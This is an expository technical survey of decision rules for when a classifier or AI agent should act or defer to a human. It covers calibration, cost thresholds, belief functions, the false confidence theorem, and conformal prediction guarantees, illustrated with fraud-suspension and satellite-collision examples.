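Suppose a classifier gives some accounts a 70% probability of fraud, and 70% of them are fraudulent. As in the earlier simplified example, only fraud justifies suspension, and a correct suspension gains 10 units while a wrong one loses 20. Compared with waiting, suspending these accounts gains an average of 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 unit per account. This average is the same whether the classifier based its 0.7 on plentiful evidence or almost none. A system that defers because its belief in fraud is only 0.65 loses that average gain of 1 unit per account.

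Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025) prove the general version in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*. No rule that uses only the classifier's score can do better than calibrating the score and comparing it with the threshold that the costs imply, which is 20/30, or 0.667, for the accounts. This is because such a rule can't distinguish between accounts with the same score, and their calibrated probability is enough to determine whether suspending them is better on average.

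### One threshold for acting and asking

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) applies Chow's rule to AI agents that can hand a task to a person. A correct action has no loss, a wrong one has loss $c_w$, and asking a person has a smaller loss $c_\ell$. The agent should act when the probability $p$ that its answer is correct is above $\tau^*=1-c_\ell/c_w$, which is 75% if the loss from an error is four times the loss from asking.

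Their first theorem states that with perfectly calibrated probabilities, τ* is the only threshold that minimises expected cost. (Strictly, it is the only one if some cases fall between any two thresholds, since otherwise a small move changes no decisions.) The second theorem covers an agent that adds the same bias μ to every probability. This agent acts when p + μ is above τ*, so its effective threshold is τ* − μ. If f(p) is the density of cases at p, the expected cost C changes with the threshold τ at the rate

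$$C'(\tau)=f(\tau)\,\big[c_\ell-(1-\tau)\,c_w\big].$$

The bracket is negative below τ* and positive above it, so the expected loss rises with the size of the bias in either direction. For example, suppose asking has a loss of 1 and an error has a loss of 4. An agent that is overconfident by 0.10 will act on a case with p = 0.65, for an expected loss of 0.35 × 4 = 1.4. An agent that is underconfident by 0.10 will ask about a case just below p = 0.85, although acting would have an expected loss of only 0.6. Each agent's choice adds 0.4 to the expected loss, so the theorem gives no reason to err on the side of caution.

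### How language models decide when to ask

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models from four families on recorded human decisions. The models predicted whether hotel guests would cancel, whether a lender would approve an application, whether readers would label a comment toxic, and which of two films a user would prefer. After each prediction, the model chose whether to act on it or escalate to a person. Most prompts stated how accurate a simple rule had been, for example that lenders approved 91% of applicants with credit scores above 700. By varying this figure, the researchers could estimate the accuracy at which each model escalated half the time.

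This implicit threshold was 53% for GPT-5-mini, 56% for Qwen3.5-9B and above 90% for four of the others. For two of those four it was above 100%, so the fitted line predicted escalation in more than half of cases even at perfect accuracy. The threshold didn't consistently rise or fall with model size, since it was lower for the larger of the two GPT-5 models but higher for the larger Qwen model. The baseline prompts gave no costs, so none of these thresholds is a mistake in itself, but a company that swaps one model for another could change its escalation policy without noticing.

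To measure calibration, the researchers removed the stated accuracy from the prompt and found which stated accuracy would have produced the same escalation rate. By this measure, the models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition. GPT-5-mini seemed well calibrated on average, with an estimated accuracy of 80% and an actual accuracy of 78%, but the gap ranged from −38 to +27 percentage points across conditions. The method is indirect because it assumes that a model uses its own estimate of its accuracy in the same way as a figure given in the prompt.

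They then scored the models against the best policy when an error carried four times the penalty of asking. When they told GPT-5-mini about the penalties and let it reason for longer, its share of correct choices rose from 64.7% to 87.1%. The same combination raised Qwen3.5-9B from 62.0% to 78.8%, although neither change helped it much alone. Fine-tuning Qwen3.5-9B on worked examples that used the stated accuracy to calculate the expected penalty brought it to almost 100%, even on the film data it had not trained on. The fine-tuned model had learned the threshold rule easily, but it still needed to be given the probability. Without a stated accuracy, it made one up, usually between 75% and 85%, and chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time at this penalty ratio.

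### Ranking cases for review

Sometimes review capacity limits how many cases a system can defer. If a team can review 200 accounts a day, the system has to rank the accounts to choose which 200 to send. Hofman, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning*, argue that it should rank cases by total uncertainty, which combines aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty, rather than by epistemic uncertainty alone.

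One way to judge a ranking of cases is by the average loss on those the system decides itself, averaged over every level of coverage (the share of cases it decides). Cases the system decides earlier count at more levels, so their losses get more weight. With three cases, the relative weights are 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 = 11/6 for the first, 1/2 + 1/3 = 5/6 for the second and 1/3 for the third. The weighted sum is lowest when the largest weight goes to the smallest expected loss, so the system should decide cases in order of increasing expected loss, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

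Suppose three networks each give one account a fraud probability of 0.5, and give another account probabilities of 0.6, 0.8 and 1.0. The networks disagree only about the second account, so a ranking by epistemic uncertainty would send that one to a reviewer and let the system decide the first. But if the average of the three networks is right, either decision about the first account has a 50% chance of being wrong, while labelling the second as fraud has only a 20% chance.

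That condition is the main assumption. The proof ranks cases by their true expected loss, but in practice the system must calculate it from its own beliefs, and Hofman and colleagues warn that poor approximations make the ranking less accurate. The three networks could all be wrong about the second account because none was trained on anything like it. The uncertainty measure should also use the same loss as the task. This gave the best rankings when Hofman and colleagues tested a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) on forest-cover data.

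Hofman and colleagues still recommend epistemic measures for detecting unfamiliar inputs and for choosing which cases to label next. Epistemic uncertainty therefore matters when deferring a decision means collecting more examples. Those examples help most with accounts that resemble few others.

### How much calibration does a decision need?

Calibration concerns one number when there are two possible answers, but with many answers, full calibration requires the whole list of probabilities to be right on average whenever the classifier outputs that list. The data needed to ensure this grows exponentially with the number of answers. *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts* (Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues, 2025) shows that a much weaker condition, decision calibration, can be enough.

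Checking it means grouping the cases by the action that looks best according to the forecast. Within each group, the average forecast must match the average outcome. The accounts fall into two groups, those the system would suspend and those it would leave open.

Suppose a cautious decision maker considers every distribution consistent with decision calibration and wants to maximise the minimum expected value across them. Expected value is linear in the probabilities, so an action's average value within a group depends only on the group's average probabilities, which the forecasts get right. Following the forecasts therefore gives exactly the average value they predict under every one of these distributions. No other policy can guarantee more, because the forecasts might be exactly right, and then following them is the best policy. So even this decision maker should act on the single estimate,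 provided the forecasts are decision-calibrated for the cases at hand.

### What an average can hide

A calibrated score is right on average over all the cases that receive it. Suppose the accounts with a score of 0.7 come from two equally large groups. In one, 95% are fraudulent, and in the other, mostly people travelling abroad, 45% are. The score is calibrated, and suspending everyone gains 1 unit per account. Suspending only the first group would gain 8.5 units on each of its accounts, or 4.25 per account across both groups, so treating the groups alike loses 3.25 units per account.

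Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the variance of the true probabilities among cases with the same score the grouping loss, V. They prove that the resulting waste is at most

$$\frac{G+L}{2}\left(\sqrt{V+(c-\tau)^2}-|c-\tau|\right),$$

where c is the calibrated probability, τ is the cost threshold, and G and L are the gain and loss from before. Here V is 0.0625 and the limit is 3.28, so the example comes close to the worst case. The limit is highest when c equals τ, because hidden differences are then most likely to put individual cases on the wrong side of the threshold.

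A lower bound helps with this only if it differs between the groups. If all of these accounts have a belief of 0.65, the system defers on all of them and gains nothing, which is worse than suspending them all.

A score can also be calibrated and still fail to separate right answers from wrong ones. In *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models*, Shen (2026) asked eleven small language models, with up to 14 billion parameters, to state their confidence in answers to multiple-choice questions. Gemma 3 12B answered 89.2% of the school science questions correctly, and after recalibration its confidence was off by only about 5 percentage points on average. But in a randomly chosen pair of one right and one wrong answer, the right one had the higher confidence only about 51% of the time (counting ties as half), compared with 50% by chance. A threshold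 on this confidence is therefore of little use for choosing which answers to pass to a person.

Models of every size had a median stated confidence between 80% and 100%. Larger models were better calibrated because their accuracy was closer to this nearly constant confidence, not because they hedged more when they were likely to be wrong.

Most common recalibration methods cannot fix this because they apply a strictly increasing function to the score, which leaves the order of the cases unchanged. Shen proves that any combination of coverage and error rate achievable after such a recalibration was already achievable before it with a different threshold. *What Does It Take to Build a Performant Selective Classifier?* (2025) finds that reducing the gap to perfect selection requires methods that can change the ranking. *Uncertainty-Driven Reliability* (2025) suggests ensembles and confidence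 scores that take the input's features into account. Ranking by belief can also change the order, since two accounts with the same probability can have different beliefs, but the new order isn't necessarily better.

### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

The most common measure of calibration, expected calibration error (ECE), is the average absolute difference between the forecast probability and the actual frequency of the event at that forecast. A forecaster with a lower ECE can still lead to worse decisions. Suppose half of all flagged accounts are fraudulent. One classifier gives every flagged account a probability of 0.5. Its ECE is zero, but 0.5 is too low to justify a suspension, so using it gains nothing. A second classifier gives half of the accounts a probability of 0.8, and 90% of those are fraudulent. It gives the other half 0.2, and 10% of those are fraudulent.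 Its ECE is 0.1, but suspending the first half gains 7 units per suspension, or 3.5 per flagged account.

The same problem appeared when Perez-Lebel and colleagues tested six pretrained models on 14 hate-speech datasets. Measures of calibration error correlated very poorly with how much recalibration improved decisions. An estimate that counted only errors on the wrong side of the cost threshold did far better, explaining 88% of the variance in the gains from one standard recalibration method.

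Even measuring calibration is hard. Rossellini, Soloff and colleagues (2025), in *Can a calibration metric be both testable and actionable?*, point out that often nobody can estimate expected calibration error from data. If every account has a different score, each score has only one outcome, which is too few to calculate a frequency. A more recent measure, distance from calibration, can be estimated but gives no guarantee about decisions. Their alternative checks calibration over intervals of forecasts, can be estimated, and does give a guarantee about decisions. *Testable and Actionable Calibration for Full Swap Regret* (2026) pursues a similar goal, with a measure meant to limit the harm to any decision maker who uses the forecasts.

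Schneider, Rochussen and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-Aligned Evaluation of Uncertainty Quantification*, ask which measures rank forecasters by their average value over some mix of decision problems. For yes-or-no decisions, each problem has its own decision threshold, so a mix is a set of weights on thresholds. No set of weights reproduces the ranking by expected calibration error (ECE), because the effect of one account's forecast on ECE depends on the forecasts for other accounts, while its effect on the value of the decisions does not.

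Three other popular measures do correspond to a mix, but an odd one:

| Measure | Weight on a cost threshold c | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | all on c = 0.5 | both kinds of error are equally bad |
| Brier score (squared error) | the same for every c | every cost ratio matters equally |
| Log loss | 1/(c(1 − c)) | extreme cost ratios matter most |

Log loss puts more weight on decision thresholds between 0.9 and 0.99 than on those between 0.5 and 0.9. Schneider and colleagues propose openly choosing plausible weights for the thresholds and using them to average the value of decisions.

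They tested this on a wind farm that sells electricity a day ahead and pays for deviations from its bid. They compared each measure's ranking of forecasting models with the ranking by actual payoffs, using a correlation that runs from −1 for opposite orders to 1 for identical ones. The median correlation was −0.24 for ECE, −0.16 for log loss and 0.16 for each of two measures with openly chosen weights. This supports their criticism of ECE more than their alternative, because 0.16 is a weak correlation and both new measures' correlations ranged from below zero to about 0.4. A designer who already knows the costs can avoid the problem by calculating the average impact on past cases that the classifier did not train on.

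### When deferring pays

Calibration also depends on the data staying the same. Shen chose confidence thresholds on science questions to keep the error rate below 20%, then applied them to questions about common misconceptions. All five models' error rates exceeded the limit, by 1.3 to 30.6 percentage points. Recalibrating on the new task reduced the excess from 12.6 to 0.9 points for Gemma 3 12B, but left it near 30 for Llama 3.1 8B. Recalibration also requires correct answers from the new task, and a system usually has none when the data start to change.

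Suppose the bank launches a travel card, and many legitimate customers start logging in from abroad. Accounts with a score of 0.7 may now be fraudulent only 60% of the time. Suspending them used to gain 1 unit on average but now loses 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A system with a belief of 0.65 defers in both cases, because its lower bound is 0.65 × 10 − 0.35 × 20 = −0.5. If s is the chance that such a slip has happened, the expected impact of suspending is

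$$(1-s)\times 1+s\times(-2)=1-3s,$$

so deferring is better only if s is greater than 1/3.

If the designer knows s, she doesn't need a lower bound. The average probability of fraud is 0.7 − 0.1s, which is below the threshold of 0.667 only when s exceeds 1/3, so she can again decide correctly from that probability alone. The lower-bound rule is for designers who can't estimate s. It always defers on these accounts, which is a mistake when s is below 1/3.

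The direction of the error also matters. If the true rate has risen to 0.8, suspending gains 4 units. With a chance u of such a rise, the expected impact becomes 1 − 3s + 3u. If rises and falls are equally likely, suspending still gains 1 unit on average, and deferring is better only if the chance of a fall exceeds the chance of a rise by more than 1/3. The lower bound is therefore useful when the probability is likely to be wrong in the harmful direction and the case is close enough to the threshold for the error to change the decision. An account at 0.9 is far enough from the threshold that it would still be worth suspending if its true rate fell to 0.8.

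The experiments of Kiyani and colleagues allow a similar calculation. They compared a policy that follows the forecast with a cautious one that protects against the worst distribution consistent with a weak form of calibration. The policies chose staffing levels for a bike-hire service and investment levels for Californian housing.

| Average value | Bikes: follow forecast | Bikes: cautious | Housing: follow forecast | Housing: cautious |
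|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary test data | 0.474 | 0.463 | 0.216 | 0.207 |
| Worst case for following the forecast | 0.393 | 0.412 | 0.155 | 0.166 |

For bikes, caution loses 0.011 on ordinary data and gains 0.019 in the worst case, so it is better on average if the chance of the worst case is above 0.011/0.030, or about 37%. For housing, the threshold is 45%. These are high chances for a worst case that the researchers constructed deliberately, although caution lost little on ordinary data.

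### Why not just raise the threshold?

A designer who worries about slips could keep the single probability and raise the threshold from 0.667 to, say, 0.717. The account with a probability of 0.7 would then go to a reviewer, and the designer wouldn't need masses or credal sets.

Raising the threshold on a calibrated probability is equivalent to the lower-bound rule if the belief always rises with the probability. For example, if the belief in fraud is always 0.05 below the calibrated probability, requiring a belief above 0.667 is the same as requiring a probability above 0.717. A higher threshold also works if the belief is the probability multiplied by a fixed reliability. When impacts have several levels, as in the full example with hijacked accounts, the two methods agree if the lower expected impact is always the same distance below the best estimate.

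A higher threshold also corrects a known, uniform bias. If the classifier is overconfident by 0.10 on every account, a threshold of 0.767 corrects the bias completely. Perez-Lebel and colleagues prove more generally that moving the threshold works as well as recalibrating, provided the true frequency never falls as the score rises. Both require the designer to estimate how the score relates to the true frequency.

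The methods can lead to different decisions when the amount of evidence varies between accounts. Suppose 720 of the 1,000 accounts similar to account A were fraudulent, as were four of the five similar to account B. With the imprecise Dirichlet model and s = 2, where s is now the number of unseen cases, the beliefs in fraud are 720/1,002 ≈ 0.72 for A and 4/7 ≈ 0.57 for B. The lower-bound rule suspends A and defers on B. No threshold on the observed frequencies can do this, because any threshold low enough to suspend A at 0.72 would also suspend B at 0.80.

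A defender of single probabilities can answer that a frequency from five cases isn't calibrated. Suppose only 60% of past accounts with four fraudulent look-alikes out of five were fraudulent. Recalibrating separately for accounts with few look-alikes would replace 0.80 with 0.60, and the system would defer without needing a lower bound. If the true rate were 80%, suspending the second account would gain 4 units on average, compared with 1.6 for the first, and the lower-bound rule would have deferred on the account with the larger expected gain. Perez-Lebel and colleagues propose recalibrating separately in each region of the data, and show that this improves decisions if each region has enough cases.

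This answer works only where the designer has outcomes to recalibrate on. For a completely new kind of account, the designer has no outcomes and so can't tell from data how far to raise the threshold. A threshold high enough to prevent the suspension of a new account with a score of 0.80 would also prevent the suspension of the account with 1,000 look-alikes, which is worth suspending. Using a lower bound can lead to different decisions for the two accounts, but only if the classifier gives the new account a wide interval.

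## What would make a lower bound trustworthy?

Before relying on the lower bounds, a designer needs a limit on how often they are too high, that is, how often the system assigns high belief to something false. Statisticians call this property validity. Neither the definition of a belief function nor the training of a neural network guarantees it.

### A limit on belief in false claims

Cella and Martin (2020), in *Strong validity, consonance, and conformal prediction*, define validity for predictions. Let Y be the true answer for the next case, A any claim about it, and α an error rate between 0 and 1. A method for producing belief functions is valid if

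$$\Pr\big(Bel(A)\ge 1-\alpha\ \text{ and }\ Y\notin A\big)\le\alpha\qquad\text{for every } A \text{ and every } \alpha,$$

whatever distribution the data come from. With α = 0.3, for example, a false claim such as "this account is fraudulent" may get a belief of 0.7 or more in at most 30% of cases. Because plausibility is one minus the belief in the opposite claim, the same condition limits how often a true claim gets a low plausibility. Cella and Martin call this strong validity. Weak validity only requires prediction sets to contain the true answer as often as advertised.

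Validity alone does not make a method useful, since total ignorance is valid simply because it never assigns belief to a false claim. The true probabilities are also valid, and so is a calibrated probability for a single claim. For example, if at most 30% of the accounts with a score of 0.7 or more are legitimate, then the legitimate accounts with such scores are at most 30% of all accounts. Cella and Martin also prove that the lower bounds of a credal set are valid whenever the set contains the true distribution. But each of these useful methods depends on knowing something about that distribution.

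They suspect that no ordinary probability distribution can be strongly valid without such knowledge, but they could not prove it. In a simulation, they computed 90% prediction intervals from a flexible Bayesian model. With 20 observations from a distribution prone to extreme values, the intervals contained the next observation only 73.1% of the time. With 40 observations, they did so 85.4% of the time.

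### False confidence

A stronger argument against ordinary probabilities comes from satellites. Operators estimate two satellites' paths from tracking data and compute the probability that they will pass within their combined radius R of each other. Balch, Martin and Ferson (2017), in *Satellite Conjunction Analysis and the False Confidence Theorem*, study what happens to this probability as the tracking gets worse. Suppose the best estimate is a miss by a distance of 5R, and the error in the estimate has a standard deviation of S in each direction. Their formula gives these results:

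| Tracking error S | Computed collision probability |
|---|---|
| 1.6 R | 0.2% |
| 3.5 R | 1.5% |
| 20 R | 0.12% |
| 160 R | 0.002% |

At first, a larger error raises the computed probability of a collision, because the satellites might be closer than they seem. Beyond a certain point, the probability spreads over such a large area that hardly any of it falls on the region where they would collide. Engineers call this probability dilution. Even if the best estimate is a direct hit, the computed probability is only $1-e^{-R^2/2S^2}$, which is 0.5% when S is 10R. An operator with tracking this poor will always be at least 99.5% confident that the satellites will miss. Errors this large are common, because satellites are metres across and the errors are usually hundreds of metres.

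Lowering the alarm threshold helps less as S grows relative to R. A NASA group treats any collision probability above 0.044% as high risk. Balch and colleagues calculate that this threshold would catch 91.2% of impending head-on collisions when S is 10R and 64.8% when S is 20R. When S is more than about 34R, it would catch none, because the computed probability cannot reach 0.044%.

The false confidence theorem generalises the problem to any method that turns data into a bounded probability density over an unknown continuous quantity θ. For any α and p strictly between 0 and 1, and any true value of θ, there is a false claim about θ such that the method has a chance of at least p of giving it a probability of at least 1 − α.

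The proof starts with a height η that the peak of the density stays below with a chance of at least p. Whenever the peak is below η, a region B of volume α/η around the true value has probability at most η × α/η = α. The claim that θ lies outside B is false, but it gets a probability of at least 1 − α because probabilities add up to one. More data may change how small B has to be, but some such region always exists.

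A belief function can avoid this, because belief withheld from "collision" does not have to go to "no collision". But Balch and colleagues point out that a belief function with only a tiny gap between belief and plausibility would have almost the same problem as a probability. So outputting intervals does not by itself make a network safe if those intervals are very narrow.

One good Bayesian reply is that the proof uses the true value to define its false claim, so nobody would normally ask about that claim. Balch and colleagues accept that analysts must check case by case whether false confidence affects a claim that matters. They think it does for satellites because the collision region is so small.

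The other reply concerns which cases to average over. Suppose the true distances between passing satellites are spread evenly over an area much larger than the tracking error. Then about five in every 1,000 passes with a computed probability of 0.5% end in a collision, so the probability is calibrated. An operator who ignores all 1,000 will miss all five collisions, but a Bayesian would blame the operator's threshold. With tracking errors of 160R, preventing one collision would take about 50,000 manoeuvres, which may not be worth it. Validity instead limits the error rate among passes that will end in a collision, however rare they are. The Bayesian answer is reasonable if the operator knows how the distances are distributed, but the case for validity is stronger if she does not.

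Balch and colleagues recommend drawing a region around each satellite's estimated position, large enough to contain the true position 99.9% of the time. They recommend manoeuvring if the two regions come within the satellites' combined radius of each other. If the errors are normal and unbiased, this limits the chance of missing an impending collision to 0.227%. Worse tracking enlarges the regions and so produces more alarms. Balch and colleagues also concede that a method with good error rates can still give plainly counterintuitive results.

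The theorem is about continuous quantities, so it does not apply directly to a choice among the labels fraudulent, hijacked and legitimate. Validity still matters for classifiers because without it, nobody knows how often the bounds are wrong.

### Belief functions from conformal prediction

Conformal prediction can produce valid bounds from almost any classifier. It scores how strange a new case looks with a given answer, then compares that score with the scores of past cases whose answers are known. *Valid inferential models for prediction in supervised learning problems* (2021) describes one such score, which divides the distance to the nearest case with the same answer by the distance to the nearest case with a different answer.

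Suppose there are 49 past accounts. To test the answer "fraudulent", the method temporarily adds the new account to the collection with that label, scores all 50, and finds the share that look at least as strange as the new one. With n past cases, the result for answer y is

$$\pi(y)=\frac{1}{n+1}\sum_{i=1}^{n+1}\mathbf{1}\{T_i\ge T_{n+1}\},$$

where T₁ to Tₙ are the scores of the past cases and Tₙ₊₁ is the score of the new one. The sum counts the cases whose score is at least Tₙ₊₁. Say the shares are 40/50 = 0.8 for fraudulent (F), 15/50 = 0.3 for hijacked (C) and 2/50 = 0.04 for legitimate (L). The usual output is a prediction set containing every answer with a share above α. At α = 0.05 the set is {F, C}.

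Cella and Martin go further and treat these shares as a plausibility contour, which lists the plausibility of each single answer. A larger claim is as plausible as the most plausible answer it contains. The whole frame must have a plausibility of 1, so this works only if the most plausible answer has a plausibility of 1. Here that answer has only 0.8, so the frame would also have only 0.8.

Drawing a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and keeping every answer whose share is above it gives a random set. The set contains all three answers with probability 0.04, only F and C with probability 0.26, and only F with probability 0.5. The missing 0.2 goes to the empty set, which means that no answer fits. One repair is to raise F's share from 0.8 to 1, which moves the 0.2 to {F}. The other is to divide every share by 0.8, which discards the empty set and rescales the remaining probabilities, as Dempster's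 rule does with conflict.

| Repair | Contour for F, C, L | Mass on {F} | Mass on {F, C} | Mass on the frame | Lower expected impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the top value | 1, 0.3, 0.04 | 0.7 | 0.26 | 0.04 | 6.72 |
| Divide by the top value | 1, 0.375, 0.05 | 0.625 | 0.325 | 0.05 | 5.90 |

The impacts are the original ones, 10 for F, 2 for C and −20 for L, so the first lower bound is

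$$0.7\times 10+0.26\times 2+0.04\times(-20)=6.72.$$

The upper bound is 10 with either repair, because every set with mass contains F.

Both repairs only raise plausibilities, which lowers beliefs or leaves them unchanged, so neither can make a valid method invalid. But dividing can enlarge the prediction sets. At α = 0.04, the original set excludes L, but after division L has a plausibility of 0.05 and joins the set. Caprio, Sale and Hüllermeier (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Regions are Imprecise Highest Density Regions*, describe raising the top value as the more efficient repair. They also prove that the original prediction set can be recovered from the credal set, as the smallest set of answers with a probability of at least 1 − α under every distribution in it. Here {F, C} has a belief of 0.96, which exceeds the 0.95 required at α = 0.05.

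But the efficient repair, raising the top value, can be dangerous for an account unlike any past one. Suppose the account's shares are 0.04 for F and 0.02 for each of the others, so it looks strange with every label. Raising the top value gives fraud a belief of 0.98 and a lower expected impact of 9.4, so the system suspends the account, whereas dividing gives a belief of 0.5 and a lower expected impact of −5, so the system defers. The overall guarantee holds with either repair, because such accounts are rare if the new cases resemble the old ones. A designer who wants the system to defer on unfamiliar accounts should check the top share before repairing it.

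### What exchangeability secures

The guarantee relies on one assumption, exchangeability, which means that every order of the 50 accounts is equally likely. The new account, with its true label, is then equally likely to have any rank in strangeness, so the true answer gets a share of α or less in at most a fraction α of cases. A false claim can get a belief of 1 − α or more only in those cases. The limit of α therefore applies to all claims together, so the designer can choose the claim after seeing the account.

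The guarantee doesn't require an accurate classifier, and a poor score just produces larger sets. But it does require exchangeability, which fails when fraudsters change their methods or the bank launches a product that attracts different customers. The guarantee is also an average over all accounts. If travellers hold a tenth of the accounts, a method with 95% set coverage might cover 99% of ordinary customers and 59% of travellers.

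Validity also does not make 6.72 a lower limit on the average impact of suspending accounts like this one. Suppose half of all accounts are fraudulent and half legitimate, and a poor classifier rates fraud as the best fit for every account. Fraudulent accounts get a belief in fraud of 1, and legitimate accounts get beliefs in fraud spread evenly between 0.5 and 1. With enough past cases, conformal prediction can produce these numbers, and they are valid. For example, a fifth of the legitimate accounts have a belief in fraud of 0.9 or more. That is 10% of all accounts, the most that validity allows.

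The system suspends an account when the belief in fraud exceeds the required 0.667. It suspends all the fraudulent accounts and two thirds of the legitimate ones, so 40% of the suspensions are wrong. Their average impact is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 20 = −2. A system can therefore use a valid belief function, act only on positive lower bounds and still lose on average.

### Credal sets with a coverage guarantee

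This could not happen if every credal set contained the true distribution for its account. Caprio, Stutz and colleagues (2024), in *Conformalized Credal Regions for Classification with Ambiguous Ground Truth*, apply conformal prediction to distributions instead of single answers. Each past case has a probability for every answer, which might come from several experts who disagree. The method scores a distribution λ by averaging the classifier's scores for the answers:

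$$e(x,\lambda)=\sum_k \lambda_k\,E(x,k).$$

Here E(x, k) is high when answer k fits case x well. The credal set contains every distribution whose score reaches a cut-off τ, which the method sets so that about a fraction 1 − α of past cases reach it. If the cases and their distributions are exchangeable, the set contains the new case's true distribution with probability at least 1 − α.

Suppose the scores for an account are 0.8 for F, 0.15 for C and 0.05 for L, and τ is 0.5. The worst distribution in the set gives F a probability of 0.6 and L a probability of 0.4. Its expected score is 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.5, which equals τ. Its expected impact is 6 − 8 = −2, so the system defers. If α = 0.05, the true expected impact falls below a bound of this kind for at most 5% of accounts.

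This is much closer to what the lower-bound rule needs, but the labels are hard to get. A bank usually records one verdict per account, so each "true distribution" puts all its probability on one answer, and the guarantee again covers only that answer. If experts supply the distributions, Caprio and colleagues guarantee coverage of the experts' combined opinion, which may differ from how often such accounts are fraudulent.

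### When the system acts on only some cases

A guarantee that holds on average over all cases can fail among the cases a system acts on. If a credal set or prediction set misses the truth for 5% of all accounts, and the system suspends 10% of all accounts, up to half the suspensions could be based on misses. The misses may well be concentrated among the suspended accounts, because an error that makes a legitimate account look fraudulent also makes the system suspend it. A calibrated probability gives a stronger guarantee because it limits the error rate among accounts with the same score, but it is difficult to make sure that the calibration holds.

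*The E-measure* (Koning, 2026) assigns evidence against a whole class of hypotheses, with the evidence against a broad hypothesis equal to the least evidence against any of its parts. Applying this to the consequences of decisions gives bounds that hold for every available decision at once, so a system can choose an action after seeing them. This differs from a guarantee that holds among the cases where the system chooses to suspend.

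Zhu, Kiyani and colleagues (2026), in *Conformal Risk-Averse Decision Making with Action Conditional Guarantee*, address the selection problem directly. Some of the same researchers had already studied a system that takes the action with the best worst case over a prediction set. That worst case serves as a certificate: the actual value is at least as high in a share 1 − α of all cases. The new method requires this for each action separately:

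$$\Pr\big(Y\in C(X)\mid \text{the system takes action } a\big)\ge 1-\alpha\qquad\text{for every } a,$$

where C(X) is the prediction set for a case with features X.

Suppose waiting is worth 0 and suspending the account is worth the impact of the suspension. The system suspends only if the set excludes L, so the certificate is at least 2 whenever it suspends an account. With α = 0.05, the average impact of a suspension is at least 0.95 × 2 − 0.05 × 20 = 0.9. With the ordinary guarantee and a system that suspends 10% of accounts, the lower bound on that average is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 20 = −9.

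Meeting the new condition is difficult because the sets determine the actions, and the actions determine which cases each guarantee has to cover. Zhu and colleagues handle this by adjusting a separate threshold for each action, which works only for a finite list of actions. They prove that the best sets yield a policy that satisfies the guarantee, but another policy may satisfy it with a higher value. For example, a specialised treatment might be best for a few easy patients, but the method may still give some of them the default treatment because borderline cases make the specialised one harder to certify. In tests on two real datasets, the method had significantly lower error rates for each action than other conformal methods, and its average utility was competitive.

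Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Conformal Selective Acting*, consider a system that keeps changing. Their main example is a hospital's language model that is updated weekly and can release or withhold each answer. An automatic verifier checks each answer against clinical rules, and the hospital allows at most 5% of released answers to fail the check. It wants this limit to hold at every moment, not just on average over the long run.

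The method runs an imaginary bet for each of 15 confidence thresholds. If an answer clears the threshold, let X be 1 − α if it fails the check and −α if it passes. If it does not clear the threshold, X is 0. The bet starts with a value of 1 and changes to

$$W_T=\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-\lambda_t X_t)$$

after T answers, where the method chooses the stake λₜ before seeing the outcome. Passes increase the value slightly and failures reduce it more. If the threshold is unsafe, the bet has no tendency to grow, and the chance that it ever reaches 1/δ is at most δ. Reaching that value is therefore strong evidence that the threshold is safe, however often the hospital checks. The system uses the most permissive threshold that has passed this test and withholds every answer until one has.

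With probability at least 1 − 2δ, the failure rate among released answers stays below α plus a margin at all times. The margin contains an allowance for drift and a term that shrinks roughly as $1/\sqrt{N}$, where N is the number of released answers. The guarantee is therefore weakest early on. After 100 answers, $1/\sqrt{N}$ is still 0.1, twice the hospital's 5% budget. Certifying a threshold is also slow. With α and δ both at 0.05, Khosravi and Huo's formulas require about 2,240 consecutive passes that clear the threshold. The hospital can collect these before releasing any answers, because the verifier also checks withheld ones.

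The theorem does not need exchangeability, but it assumes that the model changes only between answers, that the failure rate rises as the threshold becomes more permissive, and that the range of safe thresholds stays fairly stable. The guarantee also covers only failures that the verifier can detect. In experiments with 480 ordinary streams of answers, 160 streams with deliberately shifted data and five live training runs, this method was the only one of ten that satisfied the guarantee and kept releasing answers in every setting. It would be harder to use for account suspensions, because a bank may not learn the truth about an account for months.

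### A plain confidence bound on accepted cases

If the system does not change, a designer can bound its success rate directly. She freezes the rule, applies it to past accounts not used to build it, and counts the mistakes among those it would suspend. Suppose it would suspend 100 of these accounts and 80 are fraudulent. In the simplified example, where only fraud justifies suspension, the success rate must exceed 0.667. The exact one-sided 95% lower confidence bound for 80 successes in 100 is about 0.72, so the average impact is at least 0.72 × 10 − 0.28 × 20 = 1.6.

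This avoids the selection problem, because the rule selects the test accounts the same way as future ones. It needs no masses or credal sets and works equally well for a rule that uses a single probability. It does need enough accepted cases. With eight successes in ten, the observed rate is 0.8, but the bound is only 0.49. To show a success rate above 95%, the designer needs at least 59 accepted cases with no mistakes. If she tries 20 thresholds and picks the best, she should use a 99.75% bound for each, so that the total chance of error stays within 5%.

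Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, use a similar procedure for AI agents that audit patient records. On one set of cases, they choose the referral policy that meets an accuracy target with the least clinician review. They then freeze the policy and test it on another set. Two of their 16 systems, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5, were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%. To meet a 76% target, GPT-5.4 needed clinicians to review 39.2% of cases, while Sonnet 5 needed them to review 29.6%.

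The 76% target applies to agents and clinicians together. If clinicians never made mistakes, the second system could reach it with only 66% of its unreviewed audits correct, since 0.296 + 0.704 × 0.66 is about 0.76. A designer worried about the agent's performance alone should test the unreviewed audits separately.

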